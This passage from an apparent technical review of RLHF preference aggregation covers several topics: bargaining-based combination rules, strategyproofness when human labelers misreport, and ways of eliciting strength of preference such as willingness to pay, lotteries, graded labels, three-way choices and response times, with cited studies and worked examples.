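Here N is the number of people. As α approaches 0, this becomes the average, and as α goes to minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. Park and colleagues contrast its "translation independence" with the scale independence of Zhong and colleagues' product. But translation independence covers only the case where the same constant is added to everyone's reward. With α at −1, adding 2 to party 1's reward alone multiplies its term in the sum by e^(−2), which cuts its weight to 14% of the original. Comparisons don't fix the zero of any party's utility, so learned utilities would need a rule that is also unaffected by adding a different constant for each party.

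The result also depends on whether the rule combines utilities for each response or for the whole policy. Park and colleagues combine them for each response. Suppose responses A, B and C are worth (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1) to two parties. Choosing the response with the highest minimum utility selects B, which gives both parties 0.4. Choosing the policy with the highest minimum average utility selects an even mix of A and C, which gives both 0.5 on average.

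A model can also end up maximising a Nash product without anyone choosing that objective. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) studies a generative model that repeatedly retrains on its own outputs after two groups with different preferences have selected among them. If the first group has weight q and the groups' favourite outputs are far apart, the model converges to the maximum of a weighted Nash product. This product is p^q · (1 − p)^(1−q), where p is the share of outputs that are the first group's favourites, and it is largest when p = q. Simulations with q from 0.1 to 0.9 matched this prediction when the favourites were well separated. The resulting policy is the kind of proportional policy that Kim and colleagues advocate.

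There is little evidence about full-size systems. Zhong and colleagues ran small simulations, Mukherjee and colleagues simulated both of their groups, and Park and colleagues illustrated their combined rewards with sample outputs. None of these main experiments tested how the policy responds to a change in the zero point or scale of one party's learned utility. The effects described here follow from the formulas, and their typical size in a deployed model is unknown.

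Nash's name also appears in methods that don't bargain between people. Nash learning from human feedback, described earlier, involves no bargaining. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a bargaining formula to divide one response's reward among its sentences.

### Labelers who answer strategically

Labelers who know how a developer combines utilities may gain by answering dishonestly. As described earlier, a pooled fit limits the influence anyone can gain by exaggerating. Fitting each party separately and adding the results removes that limit, so a party that always picks its favourite can widen its learned utility gap as far as regularisation allows.

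*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a labeler gains by lying about what they value. Labeler 1 cares only about one feature of a response, and labeler 2 only about another. Response A scores 0.5 on both features, while B scores 0.75 on the first and 0 on the second. If the rule picks the response with the highest sum of utilities, honest answers select A, with 1 against 0.75 for B. If labeler 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, the sum for A falls to 0.5 and B wins, which raises labeler 1's true utility from 0.5 to 0.75. The paper shows that a similar lie works against maximin.

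In the worst case, one such labeler can leave everyone else with a response that is almost worthless to them. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example in which a labeler claims to care intensely about a feature that nobody values. This false claim gives the highest total utility to a response with a lot of that feature, even though the response is only very slightly better for the liar.

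Park and colleagues show that one labeler can manipulate a rule based on the minimum by exaggerating. Suppose one labeler thinks a response has a 60% probability of being the better of two, and all the others say 20%. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone assigned to each response and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives that response 33%. If the dissenter reports about 87% instead, the rule gives 60%, the dissenter's true estimate, however many labelers said 20%.

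Nash bargaining removes the incentive to exaggerate scale but leaves other incentives to misreport. In the summary example, party 1 could raise its share from 0.5 to 0.7 by claiming that its fallback was worth 0.4 instead of 0. With pairwise comparisons, a labeler could try this by overrating responses typical of the reference policy.

A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labelers may deliver only 1/k of the best achievable average utility. The proof uses Allan Gibbard's theorem that every strategyproof voting rule is a random mixture of rules that each follow a particular voter and rules that each choose between two fixed options.

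Suppose each labeler has a personal favourite worth 1 to them and almost nothing to anyone else, and one compromise response is worth nearly 1 to everybody. Following one labeler selects that labeler's favourite. A fixed pair is unlikely to include the compromise if many different responses could be the compromise. With ten labelers, the method therefore achieves about a tenth of the average utility that the compromise would provide.

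The proposed remedy estimates each labeler's weights on the features, takes the median weight for each feature and trains the policy on those medians, with an allowance for estimation error. If most people like a feature, someone who also likes it gains nothing by exaggerating. This works because the method assumes that the policy can adjust every feature independently, so only the sign of each median matters. But real features often conflict, as thoroughness and brevity do. Even if the assumption holds, labelers still have a small incentive to lie, which shrinks as each labeler provides more data.

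Kleine Buening and colleagues also state that the method approaches the policy with the highest average utility as the numbers of labelers and comparisons grow. Their proof treats the median as close to the mean in large groups, but this approximation fails when preferences are skewed. If people's weights on a feature were distributed like the preferences in the earlier 70/30 example, the median would be positive and the mean negative. The method would then promote a feature that lowers average utility, as pooled training did.

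Park and colleagues instead charge each labeler for the loss their report causes to others. Honest reporting is then the best strategy, and the combined opinion maximises total welfare as they define it. They suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or a developer could adjust labelers' pay. The method assumes that people trade money against the model's behaviour at a common rate, so it again compares utilities between people, this time through money.

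Elokda and colleagues object to money because a given payment means less to a rich person than to a poor one. They propose a fixed supply of tokens that people spend to get priority when something matters to them and earn back when they give way. Someone who claims that everything is urgent soon runs out of tokens. They prove that, under certain conditions, the resulting equilibrium maximises the product of people's long-run gains. Their examples are roads and electricity, where people compete for the same resource every day. Labelers would have a similar reason to save their tokens only if they cared about the model's behaviour on many prompts.

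## Collecting information about strength of preference

The rules in the previous section require accurate estimates of the gaps between utilities, and developers can infer those gaps from pairwise choices only by making assumptions about people's errors. They can learn more by asking people how much a difference matters, or by recording more about each choice and who made it.

### What better-or-worse labels leave out

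Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always select the best available model from labels that record only which response is better. Two developers can agree about which response is better on each of two prompts but disagree about which prompt matters more. Their labels are then identical, so an algorithm that has to choose between doing well on one prompt and doing well on the other selects the wrong model for one of the developers.

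In this theorem, each label is a fixed fact about which response is better, so repeating a comparison always gives the same answer. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that methods that infer strength of preference from choice frequencies fail. Whitfill and Slocum's case against those methods rests on problems described earlier, such as typos that are as easy to spot as dangerous errors and datasets with one judgment per pair.

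### Asking what an improvement is worth

Their alternative is to ask for willingness to pay. Labelers pick the better response, then state the most they would happily spend to get it instead of the worse one. If w is that amount, the reward model minimises the sum of

(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − w)²

over the comparisons. A version for direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the policy's implicit rewards instead. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough data to cover every prompt and response, maximising this reward selects the best available model, provided that utility is linear in money. In the earlier example, labelers might offer $4 to correct the wrong dose and $1 for the better film. Training would then put medicine first, even though labelers choose between films more reliably.

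Five labelers gave over 25,000 judgments on pairs of responses from Anthropic's dialogue data and a public chatbot-comparison site. They reported that stating a value for the strength of their preference made each judgment take about 6–10% longer. One labeler gave a value of 6.34 to their preference for an explanation of data structures over a response containing only a spreadsheet error code. A preference for a slightly more formal definition of "nuclear family" got 0.13.

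Whitfill and Slocum found that the values in these data were more peaked than a logistic distribution, with thinner tails, and took this as evidence against the Bradley-Terry model. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model requires a logistic distribution only for the errors on a given pair. The distribution of values across different pairs depends on which pairs are in the dataset.

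They also found that a model trained on the stated values predicted held-out values with a mean squared error 56% lower than one trained on ordinal labels. Part of this gain could come from more cautious predictions. If the values were pure noise, a model trained to minimise squared error would learn to predict zero, and its error would equal the variance of the values. Predictions with the same variance as the values but unrelated to them would have twice that error. A comparison with a model that always predicts zero would show how much of the 56% reflects real information.

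The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which model they preferred overall. Training on stated values favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and training on ordinal labels did so in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases. Training on stated values made an acceptable choice in 44 of these and training on ordinal labels in 16, which implies that labelers were indifferent in 12. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one that looked promising, so the true difference may be smaller.

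They then trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on the full dataset:

| | Ordinal labels | Stated values |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks the preferred response higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, substantive differences only | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, differences in style only | 66.7% | 55.6% |
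| Win rate against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since stated values helped on important pairs and hurt on stylistic ones. But both models scored close to chance on the first measure, and the results varied a lot with the KL weight. Reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 changed the first row to 50% and 65%, while raising it to 0.25 gave 34% for both models. Whitfill and Slocum report significance tests only for the three-prompt experiment.

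A simulation with error-free labels produced a much larger effect. When an existing reward model supplied the exact reward gap for each pair, the trained policy's average reward was 50% higher than with ordinal labels. That policy also did better after 2,000 training steps than the ordinal version did after 14,000. This suggests accurate cardinal labels would be valuable, but the simulation didn't test whether people can provide them.

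### What money measures

The labelers did not have to pay the amounts they stated, but Whitfill and Slocum cite studies in experimental economics that found no major difference between stated and paid amounts. If people exaggerated every amount by the same factor, only the common scale of the rewards would change. Exaggeration that varied by topic would be more serious. For example, labelers might double their amounts for medical questions because it seems responsible and costs them nothing. The labelers also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which gave them some reason to guess a typical amount instead of stating their own.

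Utility is plausibly linear in money for small amounts, but not for large ones. Suppose someone has $100 to spend and logarithmic utility for money. They would pay $9.50 for an improvement worth 0.1 units of utility and $63 for one worth 1. The second improvement is ten times as valuable, but the payment is only 6.6 times as large. This nonaffine distortion shrinks the utility gaps that matter most, such as those between dangerous and safe advice.

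Differences in wealth affect comparisons between people. If an extra dollar matters four times as much to a poor labeler as to a rich one, the rich labeler will offer about four times as much for the same improvement. Whitfill and Slocum remove such differences in scale by dividing each labeler's values by their standard deviation. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change how policies rank. But the theorem covers a single constant for the whole reward, while this procedure uses a different one for each labeler.

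Dividing each labeler's values by that labeler's own scale can undo the purpose of collecting them. Suppose one labeler judges only medical answers and offers $2 for half of the improvements and $6 for the rest, while another judges only film recommendations and offers $0.50 and $1.50. After the division, both sets of values are 1 and 3, so improvements to film recommendations count as much as improvements to medical answers. Assigning prompts to labelers at random prevents this, but the division still assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake, as variance normalisation does in bargaining. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the question of whose preferences should count by taking the developer's preferences as the target.

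### Choosing between lotteries

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery questions measure gaps between utilities without using money. In the medicine example, if the labeler makes no errors, each answer halves the remaining range for the referral's utility, so five answers narrow it to about 3% of the distance from worst to best.

A lottery can also compare the strength of preferences across prompts. A labeler could choose between a guaranteed improvement to the film recommendation and a probability p of correcting the medical error. If the labeler is indifferent when p is 1/4, the medical correction is worth four times as much as the film improvement. This works because the labeler is comparing ways the model could behave across prompts, and the impossibility theorem covers only comparisons of responses to the same prompt.

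Whitfill and Slocum mention lottery questions only as future work. The main doubt is whether people answer them consistently, since Allais's example shows that many violate the independence condition that the calculation uses. Answers to lottery questions also don't reveal how one person's unit of utility compares with another's. Asking people to compare whole models would settle the trade-offs directly, but Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a labeler might need weeks to choose between two chatbots.

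### Grades and margins

Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" are easier to give than prices. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two ways of using them that were studied with HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset with graded labels. One shifts the Bradley-Terry loss by a margin m, which is larger for stronger preferences:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) − m)

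The other multiplies the usual loss by a weight that grows with the grade. A margin encourages a larger gap but doesn't fix its size. If each pair has only one judgment, the loss keeps falling however large the gap gets, whereas the squared error in the willingness-to-pay method is lowest when the gap equals the stated value.

The developer also has to turn the grades into numbers, and this choice can change which response ranks first. In the earlier 70/30 example, 70% of people slightly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B. Suppose everyone picks the response they prefer. If a strong preference has three times the weight of a slight one, the fitted odds of A to B are 0.7 to 0.9 and B ranks first, which matches the average utility. If it has twice the weight, the odds are 0.7 to 0.6 and A ranks first.

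Grades can also reveal differences between people that plain choices do not. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study people whose utilities are weighted sums of known features. In one population, half of the people like warm responses and the other half dislike them just as strongly. In another, people are split in the same way over detailed responses. Any plain comparison splits evenly in both populations. But if the developer asks whether the warmer of two otherwise identical responses is *much* better, half of the first population says yes and nobody in the second does.

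Ge and colleagues prove that one graded answer per person can identify the whole distribution of preferences, for almost any threshold between "better" and "much better". The theorem requires everyone's weights to have the same length, everyone to use the same threshold, and the developer to be able to produce pairs that differ by a set amount in any direction. The guarantee fails if "much better" means a larger gap on medical questions than on films.

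A related problem is that a forced choice records indifference as a preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement in binary labels reflects lasting differences between people, judgments that fit neither option, or both. Letting labelers answer "no preference" would help separate these cases.

### Several answers from one person

Linking two answers from the same person also reveals such differences. In the population that divides over warmth, each person picks the warmer response either both times or neither time. In the population that divides over detail, picking the warmer response in one comparison doesn't predict picking it in another. The developer needs to know that the same person gave both answers, but not who that person was.

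Ge and colleagues work out what can be identified from a given number of plain comparisons per person, again assuming weights of equal length and pairs that differ in every direction. One comparison per person is enough to identify the average weights. Suppose we add up the feature differences between the two responses over the comparisons where a person picks the first response. If the differences point equally in all directions, the components unrelated to that person's weights cancel, so the total points in the direction of the weights. Its length is the same for everyone, so averaging over people gives the average weights times a known constant.

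This seems to conflict with the lower limit on distortion for methods that use one comparison per person. The results differ because the theorem assumes equal lengths, which excludes populations in which some people care more overall than others. That assumption provides much of the information about how strength of preference compares between people, which would otherwise have to come from the data.

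With two comparisons per person, the developer can identify the entire distribution of weights, although estimating its finer details takes more people than it would if each person answered more comparisons. Knowing the distribution, the developer can use rules that take inequality into account. Halpern and colleagues give the example of a response worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half of the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but the product of two people's utilities, one from each half, is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second. Ge and colleagues also consider average utility minus a multiple of its standard deviation across people, which is lower for the second response.

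### Choosing the best of three

A single choice among three responses can provide similar information. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half of the people have weights β and the other half have −β. Every pairwise comparison splits evenly, whatever β is. Suppose three responses differ only in warmth, with values of −1, 0 and 1, and people's choices follow the three-option version of Bradley-Terry.

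| | Cold | Neutral | Warm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half have a weight of 2 on warmth, half −2 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

Few people choose the neutral response, which shows that their preferences are divided. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier econometric result to show that one such choice per person is enough to identify the full distribution of weights, if utilities are linear in known features and those features vary enough across responses. They also present a method that sorts annotators into types and trains a policy for each type.

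*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) models each response's utility as random and allows the utilities of different responses to be correlated across people. Suppose two of three responses are differently worded refusals, the third is a full answer, and people split evenly between every pair. If the three utilities were independent and equally variable, people choosing among all three would pick each a third of the time. If people who like one refusal also like the other, the answer will win about half the time and each refusal about a quarter.

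Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, when utilities have a Gaussian distribution, best-of-three choices determine these correlations but pairwise data never can. The number of triples their method uses grows roughly with the square of the number of responses. Best-of-three choices still don't determine a common scale, nor do they determine each person's zero, because adding the same amount to all of a person's utilities doesn't change their choice.

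Some developers already collect information about strength of preference and then discard it. Each ranking by InstructGPT's labelers contained many three-way choices, but splitting the ranking into separate pairs loses the connection between the pairs. Neither method shows whether a person with predictable choices cares more or just answers more carefully. Chidambaram and colleagues' model assumes errors are equally large for everyone.

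### How long a choice takes

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate average utility from anonymous labelers who each make one choice. It assumes a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up over time with random noise. The evidence drifts at a rate v, which is the person's utility gap between the two responses. The person picks the first response if the evidence reaches b before −b, and the second if it reaches −b before b. The probability of picking the first is σ(2bv), so the choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry model with a sensitivity of 2b.

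For someone who judges the same pair many times, the average time T gives the utility gap. The evidence moves by v · T on average, and it always stops at b or −b, so

v = b · (share of first choices − share of second choices) / T

The three judges in the earlier table all picked the better response 88% of the time. If their sensitivities reflected different values of b, then compared with the careless judge with a strong preference, the intermediate judge would take 16 times as long and the careful judge with a mild preference would take 256 times as long.

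This formula doesn't work for a mixed group. In the 70/30 example with b at 0.5, B's supporters take only 43% as long to choose as A's on average, but applying the formula to the pooled choices and times still puts A ahead by 0.07. Echenique and colleagues instead count each choice as +1 or −1 and multiply it by a weight that depends on its own response time. They derive the only smooth weighting for which the average weighted choice equals the average utility gap for every mix of people. Very fast choices get a weight of about b/t, where t is the response time. With enough data, this would give the correct gap of −0.8 and put B first, so a distortion of 1, which means no loss of average utility, is possible in the limit.

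The method estimates b from the same data and assumes it is the same for everyone. If it isn't, a cautious labeler can look like one with a weak preference. The model also assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy, which makes one person's utility comparable with another's. Accidental clicks are a practical concern, because a labeler who clicks without reading would seem to have a very strong preference. The method also has to separate reading time from decision time, which is likely to be harder for long responses than for the simple options in psychology experiments.

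Echenique and colleagues tested the method on 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and $10 later. They compared the estimated weights on money and delay with the average of weights fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 choices, the estimate from response times was about 4° from that average, and the standard fit was 6–7° away. Both errors are small, and the experiment involved no text. But response times take almost no effort to record, and standard preference datasets don't include them.

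### Knowing who made each choice

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that anonymous comparisons can't reveal even which response has the highest average utility. They then ask how much information about annotators would help. The least demanding option is to link two labels from the same person. Such pairs of labels show how much choice probabilities vary between people, which gives an estimate of V, the variance of their utility gaps. If g is the average gap, the probability that a random person picks the first response is approximately

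σ(g) + ½ · σ″(g) · V

Standard DPO uses only the first term. The second term corrects for some of the disagreement between people, and in a small simulation it moved the policy closer to the best policy.

The correction can also increase the error. In the 70/30 example, the ordinary fit puts A ahead by 0.055, and applying the correction to this fit raises A's lead to 0.10, although B is better on average. The variance measures how widely people differ, but not whether all the strong preferences are on one side. The sign estimator of Aouad and colleagues fails on this example for the same reason.

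If representatives of every type of person label each pair, an exact method exists. It keeps only the pairs on which all types agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that everyone picks the first response rather than everyone picking the second are the product of the individual odds:

e^(g₁) · e^(g₂) · … = e^(g₁ + g₂ + …)

The log-odds among unanimous judgments therefore equal the sum of the types' utility gaps, and dividing by the number of types gives the average.

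This can waste almost all the data. Suppose there are ten equally common types, seven that prefer A by 1 and three that prefer B by 5. The gaps sum to −8, so the average is −0.8, as it should be. But ten labels, one from each type, would be unanimous only about once in 10,000 attempts, and unanimous for A only once in 30 million. Shirali and colleagues prove that methods that train the policy directly cannot avoid this waste, because with more than three types, any loss they use that converges to the right policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

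They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B with three simulated types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. For policies trained directly, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%. They built the unanimous dataset by repeatedly sampling labels for each pair until the three types agreed, so the comparison doesn't account for the data lost by discarding disagreements.

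The practical alternative is to fit a separate reward model to each type and relabel the data with the average of their rewards. This uses every label but requires more training and storage. It also gives more weight to types who answer more consistently, unless the developer adjusts for differences in sensitivity.

### Which data supply what

None of these methods fixes the zero of a prompt's utility, because they all measure differences between responses. The missing zero is harmless for standard training and for sums of utilities. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, a weighted sum is the only way to combine people's utilities for each response that is unaffected by the arbitrary constant in each person's utilities. Maximin needs a common zero, so it would still require judgments against a fixed standard, such as whether a response is acceptable.

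The table shows what the methods contribute to the other missing information.

| Data | Scale across prompts | Shape of the utility | Comparison between people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to pay | Yes, if people exaggerate equally on every topic | Yes, if utility is linear in money | Only if a dollar is worth the same to everyone |
| Choices between lotteries | Yes, if the lotteries span several prompts | Yes, if people maximise expected utility | No |
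| Graded labels | Partly, if grades mean the same on every prompt | Roughly, depending on the numbers given to the grades | Only if everyone uses the grades alike |
| Two comparisons per person, or best of three | No | Corrects for pooling different people, but not for a wrong choice model | Only if people's errors or overall stakes are equal |
| Response times | Yes, if caution and noise don't vary by prompt | Yes, if the drift-diffusion model holds | Only if everyone's evidence is equally noisy |
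| Labels from every type of person | No | Corrects for pooling, if Bradley-Terry holds for each type | Only if all types are equally sensitive |

Willingness to pay and lotteries are the most direct measures for a developer mainly concerned with the trade-off between medicine and films, and each can be used to check the other. If a labeler would pay four times as much for the medical correction as for a film improvement, but is indifferent between a certain film improvement and a 10% chance of the correction, which implies a ratio of ten, at least one answer is misleading. Comparisons between people can't be checked this way, because two measures can agree and still both understate how much a poor or hesitant labeler cares.
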